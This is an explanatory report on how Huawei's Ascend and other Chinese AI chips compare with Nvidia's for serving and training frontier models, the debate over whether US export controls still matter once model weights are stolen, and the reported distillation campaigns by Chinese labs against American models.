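# Chinese AI chips for serving frontier models and for training them

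## What serving and training a model demand of a chip

Chinese AI chips are processors that Chinese companies design to train and run large neural networks, mostly as substitutes for the Nvidia chips whose sale to China the United States restricts. Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms and electronics company, leads the domestic designers with its Ascend line, which it started in 2018. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others make rival chips. Ascend chips are much slower than Nvidia's at arithmetic but trail by less in the speed at which they move data out of memory. Running a finished model depends more on memory speed and training a new one depends more on arithmetic, so the Chinese chips do better at running models than at training them. This matters for export policy because a country can get a strong model without paying for the original training, either by stealing it or by training a cheaper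 model on its outputs (distillation), but it still needs many chips to put that model to wide use.

### Weights, tokens, prefill and decode

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and afterwards anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, a chip multiplies a numerical representation of the text so far by the weights, layer after layer, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

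Serving a model, also called inference, has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. Because every token of the prompt already exists, the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and it must go through the weights again for each new token.

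In each layer the model also compares the current token with all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens each time, the chip stores two short lists of numbers for each of them, a "key" and a "value", in the KV cache. The cache sits in memory beside the weights and grows with the length of the conversation. In the ordinary design, the chip rereads it for every token it writes. Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), a set of slides from April, puts the KV cache for AI agents (systems that work through long tasks in many steps) at one to ten terabytes. Huawei sells storage for this purpose, so its figure may be too high, but agents carry far longer histories than chatbots.

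### Four properties, five chips

How well a chip handles this work depends mostly on its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and links to other chips. Arithmetic speed is the number of multiplications and additions the chip can complete each second, measured in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, a thousand trillion operations a second). It varies with the number format. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4, and using fewer bits saves memory and usually speeds up arithmetic. Memory capacity limits how much of the model and its KV cache a chip can hold. Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes a second (TB/s), is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. The leading AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Links to other chips matter because no single chip can hold a frontier model.

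| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP8 speed | FP4 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | none (0.8 PFLOPS in FP16) | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2.0 PFLOPS | none |
| Nvidia B300 | 268 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 4.5 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS |

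The figures in the Ascend rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, from September 2026, except for the 910C's 16-bit speed, which comes from Tom's Hardware's earlier look at the same roadmap. The figures in the B300 row come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. All the speeds are peak "dense" figures, which assume that the chip performs every operation. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some operations. For example, it lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FP8 operations a second, double the dense figure.

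The 910C was Huawei's flagship in 2025. Its 2026 generation comes in two versions built around the same processor die. Announcing them in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) said the 950PR uses cheaper memory and is for prefill and recommendation systems, which need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is for decode and training. The research institute Epoch AI suspects that China's shortage of HBM also influenced the split. An image said to be of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the processor for ordinary HBM, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei used something closer to the slower memory found in phones and kept its HBM for the 950DT.

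Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. The B300 is from the later Blackwell Ultra generation, and Nvidia rates its successor, Rubin, at 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 35 PFLOPS of dense FP4. The B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of the 950DT and 4.5 times its FP8 speed, but only about twice its memory and memory bandwidth. Much of the argument about Chinese chips and stolen models depends on the gap being wider in compute speed than in memory.

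Finished products can also fall short of the announced numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory, 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4 compute, all below the chip's headline specifications.

### How many chips it takes to hold a model

A parameter takes up one byte in an 8-bit format, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 1.6 TB at 8 bits and 0.8 TB at 4 bits. The weights alone take at least 13 chips with 128 GB of memory each at 8 bits, and 7 at 4 bits. The same model needs 20 H100s at 8 bits and 10 at 4 bits, because each H100 has less memory. It fits on 6 B300s at 8 bits and 3 at 4 bits, with almost no room to spare.

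The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights, and for a busy service it can outgrow them. Ten terabytes of cache, the upper end of Huawei's range, would fill another 79 chips of 128 GB. Huawei offers a system that moves KV caches from the chips' own memory to shared storage and retrieves them when a user returns to a conversation, so that the chips need not redo the prefill. Huawei claims that this cuts the wait for the first token by up to 90%, but the claim covers long prompts that the system has already processed, which is the favourable case.

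Nearly all models of this size are mixture-of-experts models, in which much of the network is divided into "experts" and a router sends each token to only a few of them. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that it uses about 48 billion of them for an average token, ranging from 33 to 56 billion depending on the input, and leaves about 97% of the model idle. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion, choosing 16 of its 896 experts. The chips must hold all the experts in memory because any token may need any of them, but the arithmetic for each token stays small. This helps chipmakers whose chips have limited computing power.

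### Why decode waits on memory

If a model uses 48 billion parameters per token and stores each in 8 bits, the chip must read 48 GB of weights to generate each token. A 950DT reads 4 TB a second from memory, so it can generate at most about 83 tokens a second for a single request. The same calculation gives limits of about 67 on a 910C, 70 on an H100, 167 on a B300 and 33 on a 950PR. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve the data read per token and double each limit.

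This simplified calculation leaves out the KV cache, which the chip must also read, and assumes that one chip holds the whole model. When several chips each hold a slice of every layer, they can read their slices at the same time. A single request can then run faster, up to the point where the chips spend most of their time passing results to one another.

Arithmetic speed hardly limits token generation here. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or some 96 billion operations in total. A chip running at 1 PFLOPS could do that more than 10,000 times a second. At 83 tokens a second, the 950DT uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

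In prefill, by contrast, computation takes much longer than reading the weights from memory. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, perhaps a long report or a folder of code, takes about 9.6 quadrillion operations in the same model, or nearly ten seconds at a 950PR's full FP8 speed. Even if the prompt uses every expert, reading all 1.6 TB of weights once takes one second at the 950PR's modest 1.6 TB/s. Spreading the model over 13 chips shortens both times by the same factor. Faster memory would shorten prefill very little, which is why Huawei could economise on the 950PR's memory.

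Large services reduce this idle arithmetic capacity by batching users' requests. The chip fetches a block of weights once and uses it to advance many conversations by one token each. If fifty users could share the same 48 GB of weights, the 950DT in the example would generate over 4,000 tokens a second in total, while each user would still receive at most 83. Total output rises with batch size until the chip reaches its arithmetic limit or the users' KV caches fill its memory.

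Batching helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens go to different experts and a large batch uses nearly all of them. In the worst case, a chip reads everything in its memory at each step. A 950DT with full memory needs 36 milliseconds for that (144 GB at 4 TB/s), which gives each user about 28 tokens a second, however many users share the step. A B300 needs about 34 milliseconds, because it has twice the bandwidth but nearly twice the memory to read. A 950PR needs 80 milliseconds, which would give each user 12 or 13 tokens a second. A 950DT can therefore give each user roughly the same speed as a B300, but the B300 can serve more users at once because it has more room for their KV caches and far more computing power.

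In practice, batches can reach dozens or hundreds of users per chip. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis on a rack of GB300s, the rack version of the B300, with each user receiving about 35 tokens a second. Each chip delivered 1,920 tokens a second with one serving program and 9,228 with another, enough for about 55 and 264 users. Software made this nearly fivefold difference on the same hardware, and any comparison of Chinese and American chips carries the same kind of uncertainty.

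### Links and supernodes

Spreading a model over more chips than it needs helps with the worst case just described. With 1.6 TB of weights divided among 384 chips, each chip holds about 4 GB, which a 910C can read in just over a millisecond. But this adds traffic between chips, because in every layer each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back.

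Chipmakers therefore build supernodes, groups of dozens to thousands of chips on a network fast enough that software can treat the group as one machine. Nvidia's standard supernode, the NVL72, puts 72 chips in a rack. Each chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the others in the rack, but only a ninth of that beyond it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks at about 0.4 TB/s per chip. Its links are slower than the NVL72's, but they join far more chips, which together have about 49 TB of memory. That is enough for the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and tens of terabytes of KV cache. Cunningham considers a group of 384 chips about the right size for serving V4, the 2026 model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, because an eight-chip server would have to keep passing data to its neighbours.

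Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much more ambitious on paper, with 8,192 950DT chips in the version Xu announced. The one Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware, though Huawei still says the design scales to 8,192. At that scale, the network can no longer give every pair of chips full speed. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system, and traffic between distant chips has to share the network's upper levels. Performance therefore depends on whether the software can keep heavy traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei arguably most competitive with Nvidia in large systems, but adds that Huawei has not published the network measurements an outsider would need, and that there are too few results from real workloads to show that size makes up for weaker chips.

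### What training adds

Training begins like prefill. The chips run a batch of text through the model, with every token known in advance, and compare its predictions with the words that actually follow. Then they work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so each token of training text takes roughly six operations per active parameter where serving takes two. The usual estimate of the whole is

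total operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens. With 48 billion active parameters, training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, it would have taken about 33 times as many, or 3.4 × 10²⁶. Cunningham, who did this calculation, considers it correct only to an order of magnitude because the formula leaves out attention (the comparison of each token with earlier ones), routing and communication. By this estimate, training took about as many operations as processing a billion of the 100,000-token prompts in the example above.

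Training a frontier model is too much work for a single group of chips to finish in a reasonable time, so a developer divides it among thousands or tens of thousands of chips. At every step the chips must combine their changes to the weights before any of them can go on, so one slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others. Developers save the state of the run at intervals so that they can restart after a failure, but both saving and restarting take time. Failures disrupt serving much less, because an operator runs many separate copies of the model. When a chip fails, only the requests on that copy are affected, and the operator can send them to another copy.

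Post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from its main body of text, falls somewhere between the two. Much of it consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights in favour of the better ones. Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, which separate copies of the model can do as in ordinary serving, but updating the weights still requires a tightly connected cluster. In Cunningham's model of the hardware, which is based on specifications and reported utilisation, one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in serving and eight to ten in training.

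### Counting in H100s

Analysts often express the total computing power of a fleet of different chips as a single number, usually in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. For the 910C, which has no FP8 arithmetic, it compares FP16 speeds instead. By this measure, a 950PR or 950DT counts as about half an H100, a 910C as 0.8 and a B300 as 2.3.

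This works tolerably for training and prefill but can be badly misleading for decode. The 950DT counts for less than the older 910C despite having more memory and bandwidth, and the same as the 950PR, though its memory is two and a half times faster than the 950PR's. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, the 950DT equals 1.2 H100s, the 910C just under one, the 950PR about half and the B300 2.4. Epoch AI says its measure ignores memory, supernode size, workload type and software. It expects Huawei's real performance to be lower than one would expect from the count, because CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. An estimate of China's computing power in H100-equivalents is therefore a poor guide on its own to how many users a Chinese fleet could serve.

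### What US export controls cover

American export controls affect these properties at three points in the supply chain. They limit which finished AI chips companies may sell to China, which is why Nvidia made the H20, a slower chip, for that market. Since December 2024 they have also covered HBM, which affects both memory bandwidth and the number of chips China can make. And they cover chipmaking machines, above all the advanced lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Without those machines, in Epoch AI's assessment, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade, while TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Less dense circuits mean less arithmetic per chip, which explains much of Huawei's arithmetic deficit. The controls have not cut off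 all supply. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's wafers through an intermediary, and Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of HBM before the rule on memory took effect.

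## Three views on whether chip controls still matter once the weights are held

Once a Chinese company or ministry has a frontier model's weights, American export controls on chips can still limit how many people and programs it can serve with the model and whether it can train a successor. Analysts disagree about how much those limits matter. Some think Chinese chips now serve large models well enough that controls mostly raise the price. Others think China makes far too few chips for wide use of any model. A third view, between these two, is that a state can always find chips for a few urgent purposes, but controls still limit everything that needs many chips.

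Nearly all of these analysts wrote about Chinese labs running their own models, and only a few mention theft. Their arguments mostly apply to stolen models too, because a stolen model puts the same load on a chip as a Chinese one of the same size and design.

### Good enough, at a higher price

Ryan Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning, made the most detailed case for Chinese chips in August 2026, together with the newsletter Tech Buzz China. He worked from a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, answered investors' questions. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham estimated that such a fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, input and output combined, with most requests going to V4 Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two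 V4 models. This estimate allowed for breakdowns and uneven demand. From DeepSeek's revenue and prices, he estimated its actual demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He concluded that the fleet could plausibly handle all of that traffic and much of the company's post-training.

If he is right, one of China's best-known labs can serve its customers with about 1% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But the estimate depends on the small model handling some of the traffic. With all traffic on the larger V4 Pro, the same fleet would serve 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, which covers only the lower part of the range of demand. Anyone who stole a frontier model would presumably want to run a model at least as demanding as V4 Pro.

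At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reported for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the program already carries large-scale traffic for the V4.1-Flash model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek calculates that each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told the newspaper that this was "a mature system tested by massive user traffic" rather than a laboratory demonstration. The figures are DeepSeek's own, for a model whose designers also tuned the software, and revenue per card does not show how many cards China has. Still, they make it hard to argue that Ascend chips cannot run a commercial service.

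Cunningham accepts that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but he thinks they increasingly "shape how they design models and clusters" and have less and less effect on whether China can build the models at all. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is an example. The company said that memory was the main bottleneck on its domestic chips. Its engineers used a form of attention that examines less of the context at each step, and stored recurring token patterns in a block of 135 billion parameters so that the model can look them up instead of recomputing them. Kyle Chan similarly told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs focus on efficiency partly because they have limited access to computing power.

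This part of the argument weakens when the weights are stolen. Meituan could design LongCat around its chips, and a lab that distils a foreign model into one of its own can do the same. Someone who copies an American lab's weights gets a design that suits that lab's hardware, and can change it only within limits.

The extra cost of doing without Nvidia also depends on whether one measures arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Huawei has published no authoritative price for the 950DT. If it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, against roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth from either company. The extra cost could therefore be small for decode, though Huawei's weaker software would add to it.

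Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other chip executives make a related argument, that bans push China to develop its own advanced chips and the machines to make them. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a "failure" (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). He has also described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* tries to rebut. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, since Nvidia expected restrictions on a single chip, the H20, to cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter.

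Chip controls could still plausibly help Huawei by pushing Chinese labs onto its Ascend chips. Nvidia's software became good partly because the leading labs kept running into its faults and reporting them. If Chinese labs have to use Ascend, they will find the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei will learn early what the next models need. Epoch AI takes this feedback loop seriously but thinks it has barely begun, because Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency for its own reasons. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that February that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the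 semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow that effort, but Beijing seems unlikely to give it up.

The CSIS report supported controls but warned that they could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". It said their success depended on preventing large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. DeepSeek's use of Ascend suggests that such an alternative now exists for serving, at least at one lab.

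Some who share these doubts want to add other controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons for thinking that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint: algorithms that need less hardware, gaps in enforcement, and a growing grey market. It proposes combining thresholds on training compute with restrictions on what users may ask of a model and checks on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud. Jason Hsu (2026), of the Hudson Institute, agrees that "chip denial alone cannot deliver lasting leverage". But restrictions on queries and cloud access work only while the model runs on someone else's servers. Once a state has the weights on its own machines, chip supply is the only one of these controls that still affects its use of the model.

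### Too few chips

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of December 2025, Chris McGuire describes the purpose of the controls as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models "at scale". His argument concerns total computing power, so a few well-run Ascend clusters do not contradict it. He put the best American chips at about five times the arithmetic power of Huawei's best, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei is trying to compensate by making more chips, so McGuire generously assumed that it would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total.

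His generous case for 2025 turned out to be reasonable. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends that year, but it still expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth but is still far behind. If it has only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI projects that its 2028 output will be about 3% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth and 1% by computing power.

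A small share of Nvidia's output is not necessarily a shortage, though. Nvidia supplies most of the world, and a fiftieth of its production could still be enough for the uses China cares about. McGuire argues that a shortage follows because Chinese supply is growing linearly while demand grows exponentially. Converted with the ratios given earlier, supply in his generous case does grow almost linearly, at roughly 0.6, 1.3 and 2 million H100-equivalents in successive years, but he chose those production figures himself. For demand he cites the computing power of the largest training runs, which has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, but a holder of stolen weights does not need to do that training.

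The case for a shortage of chips for serving has to rest on other evidence. After the Beijing lab Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, demand for its coding product was so high that the company cut new sign-ups to 20% of the previous daily number, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. The same article interprets DeepSeek's frequent service problems as signs of an overloaded fleet, and DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. But in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025, the historian Chris Miller said that renting a GPU reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. He thought this could mean that China was not short of chips, or only that few people there wanted them. The price comparison is now old, as is some of the evidence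 of shortage, which predates DeepSeek's service on the 950DT.

Newer kinds of model strengthen the case that chip controls still matter. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so a request that once occupied a chip for one second may occupy it for ten. Agents multiply this again, since they may call the model hundreds of times for one task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what this means for theft. It supposes that the computing power spent on training stays at about the level of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, while the amount spent on running models rises a hundredfold. The thief would then avoid a training cost that falls about fourfold each year, but would still have to pay to run the model. At anything like the scale on which people use leading models today, running the stolen model would cost far more than training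 it. If training budgets keep rising instead, theft saves more, but the thief must still pay the running costs.

A shortage of serving chips can also slow research. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference capacity now sets the pace of AI progress, because developers use running models to produce training data and do part of the research, so a small early lead can compound. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith similarly said computing power would likely decide the competition, since it lets a country train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more. The American advantage is already large between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

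Distillation relieves some of this pressure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that the American company's chips generate the answers the Chinese lab trains on, so the lab can keep its own chips for other work. This helps the lab make a model but doesn't increase its capacity to serve that model to millions of users.

### Limits on scale, but not on a state's priorities

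Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, comes closest to the middle position. He set out its main argument in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (RAND, spring 2025), where he argues that it is "harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem". He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost each and has little room to try anything else. Similarly, a country short of chips can still finish one important project, but it will have fewer companies at the frontier, train fewer models at the same time, deploy them less widely and have less to sell abroad.

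Heim also compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. He put US computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, which would allow the United States ten times as many such workers, but the chart published with the article gives the two countries 77% and 12% of the total, a ratio of about six. These are national totals, so they are of little help in judging whether one ministry can staff one office with AI workers.

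A few months earlier, he had told ChinaTalk that training may take tens of thousands of GPUs but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, and that stealing this file is a "shortcut" that reduces or even removes the need for the GPUs. He said that leaks of American labs' intellectual property completely undermine export controls. But he also said that a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million, and would collect less revenue and less data for its next model. He thought the ban on HBM probably hurt deployment more than training. These statements are consistent if theft defeats the controls as a limit on getting a model but not as a limit on using it widely.

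Neither Heim, in either piece, nor the other writers discussed here say outright that controls cannot deny a state with stolen weights its few priority uses but can still limit its mass agent labour, its AI exports and its next model. That conclusion is a composite, and the half about priority uses has the least support. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* comes close, arguing that concentrated computing power matters and national totals do not, so China no more needs parity in chips than a nuclear power needs parity in warheads. But the paper is about whether one Chinese lab could match American training runs, which it expects to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may require millions of GPUs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and that a thief could strip out a model's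 safeguards, but it does not estimate how many chips either would take.

Another difficulty for the composite view is that a priority use may itself need many chips. Helping a small team of analysts or weapons designers takes few, but reading everything an intelligence service intercepts, or running a large number of hacking agents around the clock, could take a great many, and a government might rank those uses just as high. Efficiency gains, however, reduce the number of chips a use needs. Heim noted that a task that once took 500 GPU-hours might later take 100, so a use that is out of reach this year may become feasible without more chips.

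### What they agree on

Cunningham, McGuire, Epoch AI and Heim all rate Huawei's chips well below Nvidia's, and those who compare training with serving find a larger gap in training. They also agree that the controls have created real difficulties. Epoch AI writes that they have made competing with Nvidia "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. Huang, by contrast, thinks the controls have backfired.

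Part of the remaining disagreement comes from using different measures. Cunningham compares a fleet with the needs of one lab, McGuire compares a country's output with Nvidia's, and Heim compares what two whole economies can do. A fleet can pass Cunningham's test and fail the other two. The rest of the disagreement is over eight factual questions.

1. How fast do Huawei's chips serve a large model? DeepSeek reports first-rate speed and cost on the 950 series, while Epoch AI doubts that Ascend chips live up to their specifications. Independent measurements on a model of frontier size would do most to settle this.

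2. What does a model lose when its holder converts it to a number format that the chip supports? DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C, which lacks FP8, in the integer format INT8. If conversion costs little quality, China's older chips remain useful for serving a stolen model.

3. How many chips can China make? Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, after which output depends largely on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

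4. How much do other Chinese chipmakers add? McGuire's and Epoch AI's comparisons with Nvidia count Huawei alone. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80% of Chinese production of AI computing power, so the others would add roughly a quarter to its total, but several of them compete with Huawei for the same memory.

5. Can China train the next model on its own chips? Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a program on the scale of Kimi K3. If frontier training grows as fast as McGuire expects, that will soon be too few, and a country relying on stolen weights would have to steal or distil again each time its model fell behind.

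6. Can labs keep Nvidia chips for training and use Chinese ones for serving? DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Every Ascend that takes over serving then frees an Nvidia chip for that work, and the two fleets together are worth more than either count suggests.

7. Would imported inference chips change the balance? McGuire thinks large sales would give China years' worth of extra computing power, whereas Huang thinks that refusing to sell builds up Huawei.

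8. How many chips does a state need for intelligence and military work? If the answer is a few thousand, no plausible estimate of Chinese production puts that work out of reach. If it is several hundred thousand, the state would be competing for chips with its own companies, and controls would limit its priority uses too.

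## How a stolen model differs from a distilled one

A Chinese lab that steals an American model's weights can run the model as it is, while a lab that distils it must still train its own model. Most of the evidence on how well Chinese chips serve large models comes from models that Chinese labs designed themselves, so that evidence applies more directly to distilled models than to stolen ones.

### What each route provides

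Whoever holds a stolen weights file has every ability the model had when it was stolen, which may be more than the American company has ever sold to the public. The file also reveals much of the design, such as the number of layers and experts. But the rules for combining the weights, such as how the router picks experts or which earlier tokens each layer examines, are in the program that runs the model. A thief who took only the weights would have to work out any unusual rules by trial and error until the model wrote sensible text. Labs may also use a small "draft" model that guesses the next few tokens for the large one to check. Without it, the stolen model would give equally good answers more slowly.

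A stolen model's design will suit Nvidia's chips, or those that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres, and the thief gets no updates. The thief could refine the model through post-training, but that requires chips, training data and engineers who understand someone else's design.

A lab that distills a model has less to start from than one that steals it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses for a stronger model's output: supplying new training examples, providing step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, cleaning existing data, and grading the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. All four help to train a model, so the lab still needs a pre-trained base model and the chips to train it. The resulting model usually falls short of the original. The White House science office wrote in an April 2026 memo that models from covert distillation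 "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

In return, the lab can design the model for Chinese chips, as Meituan did with LongCat, and can later improve it without changing the design. The July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash has the same architecture and size as the April preview, according to Cunningham, and its gains come from extra post-training. Such an update changes only the model's weights, whatever data it uses, so the lab's existing serving software still works. A distiller can therefore upgrade a model repeatedly without porting it again, while someone who steals a newer foreign model may have to port it from scratch.

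### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese labs of the same practice in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the labs had used services that resell access.

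In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and named seven labs in all (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

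| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
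| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

Only some of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed its answers off as their own, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning transcripts it had already collected. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and also used Claude to help with its AI research. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

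On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory making similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Chinese lab StepFun, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted. At the end of that month OpenAI made a somewhat narrower accusation against Moonshot. It said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

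China's commerce ministry called the advisory's allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told US officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

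Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation. It quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also named SenseTime three months later.

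Anthropic competes with these labs and favours export controls, so it has reasons to publicise the campaigns. It attributed the February traffic using internet addresses, account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't easily check any of this evidence. Still, two rival companies and three government agencies have made the allegations, and those who replied defended the practice at least as much as they denied the facts. It seems likely that labs distilled American models at scale, but much less clear how much they gained from it.

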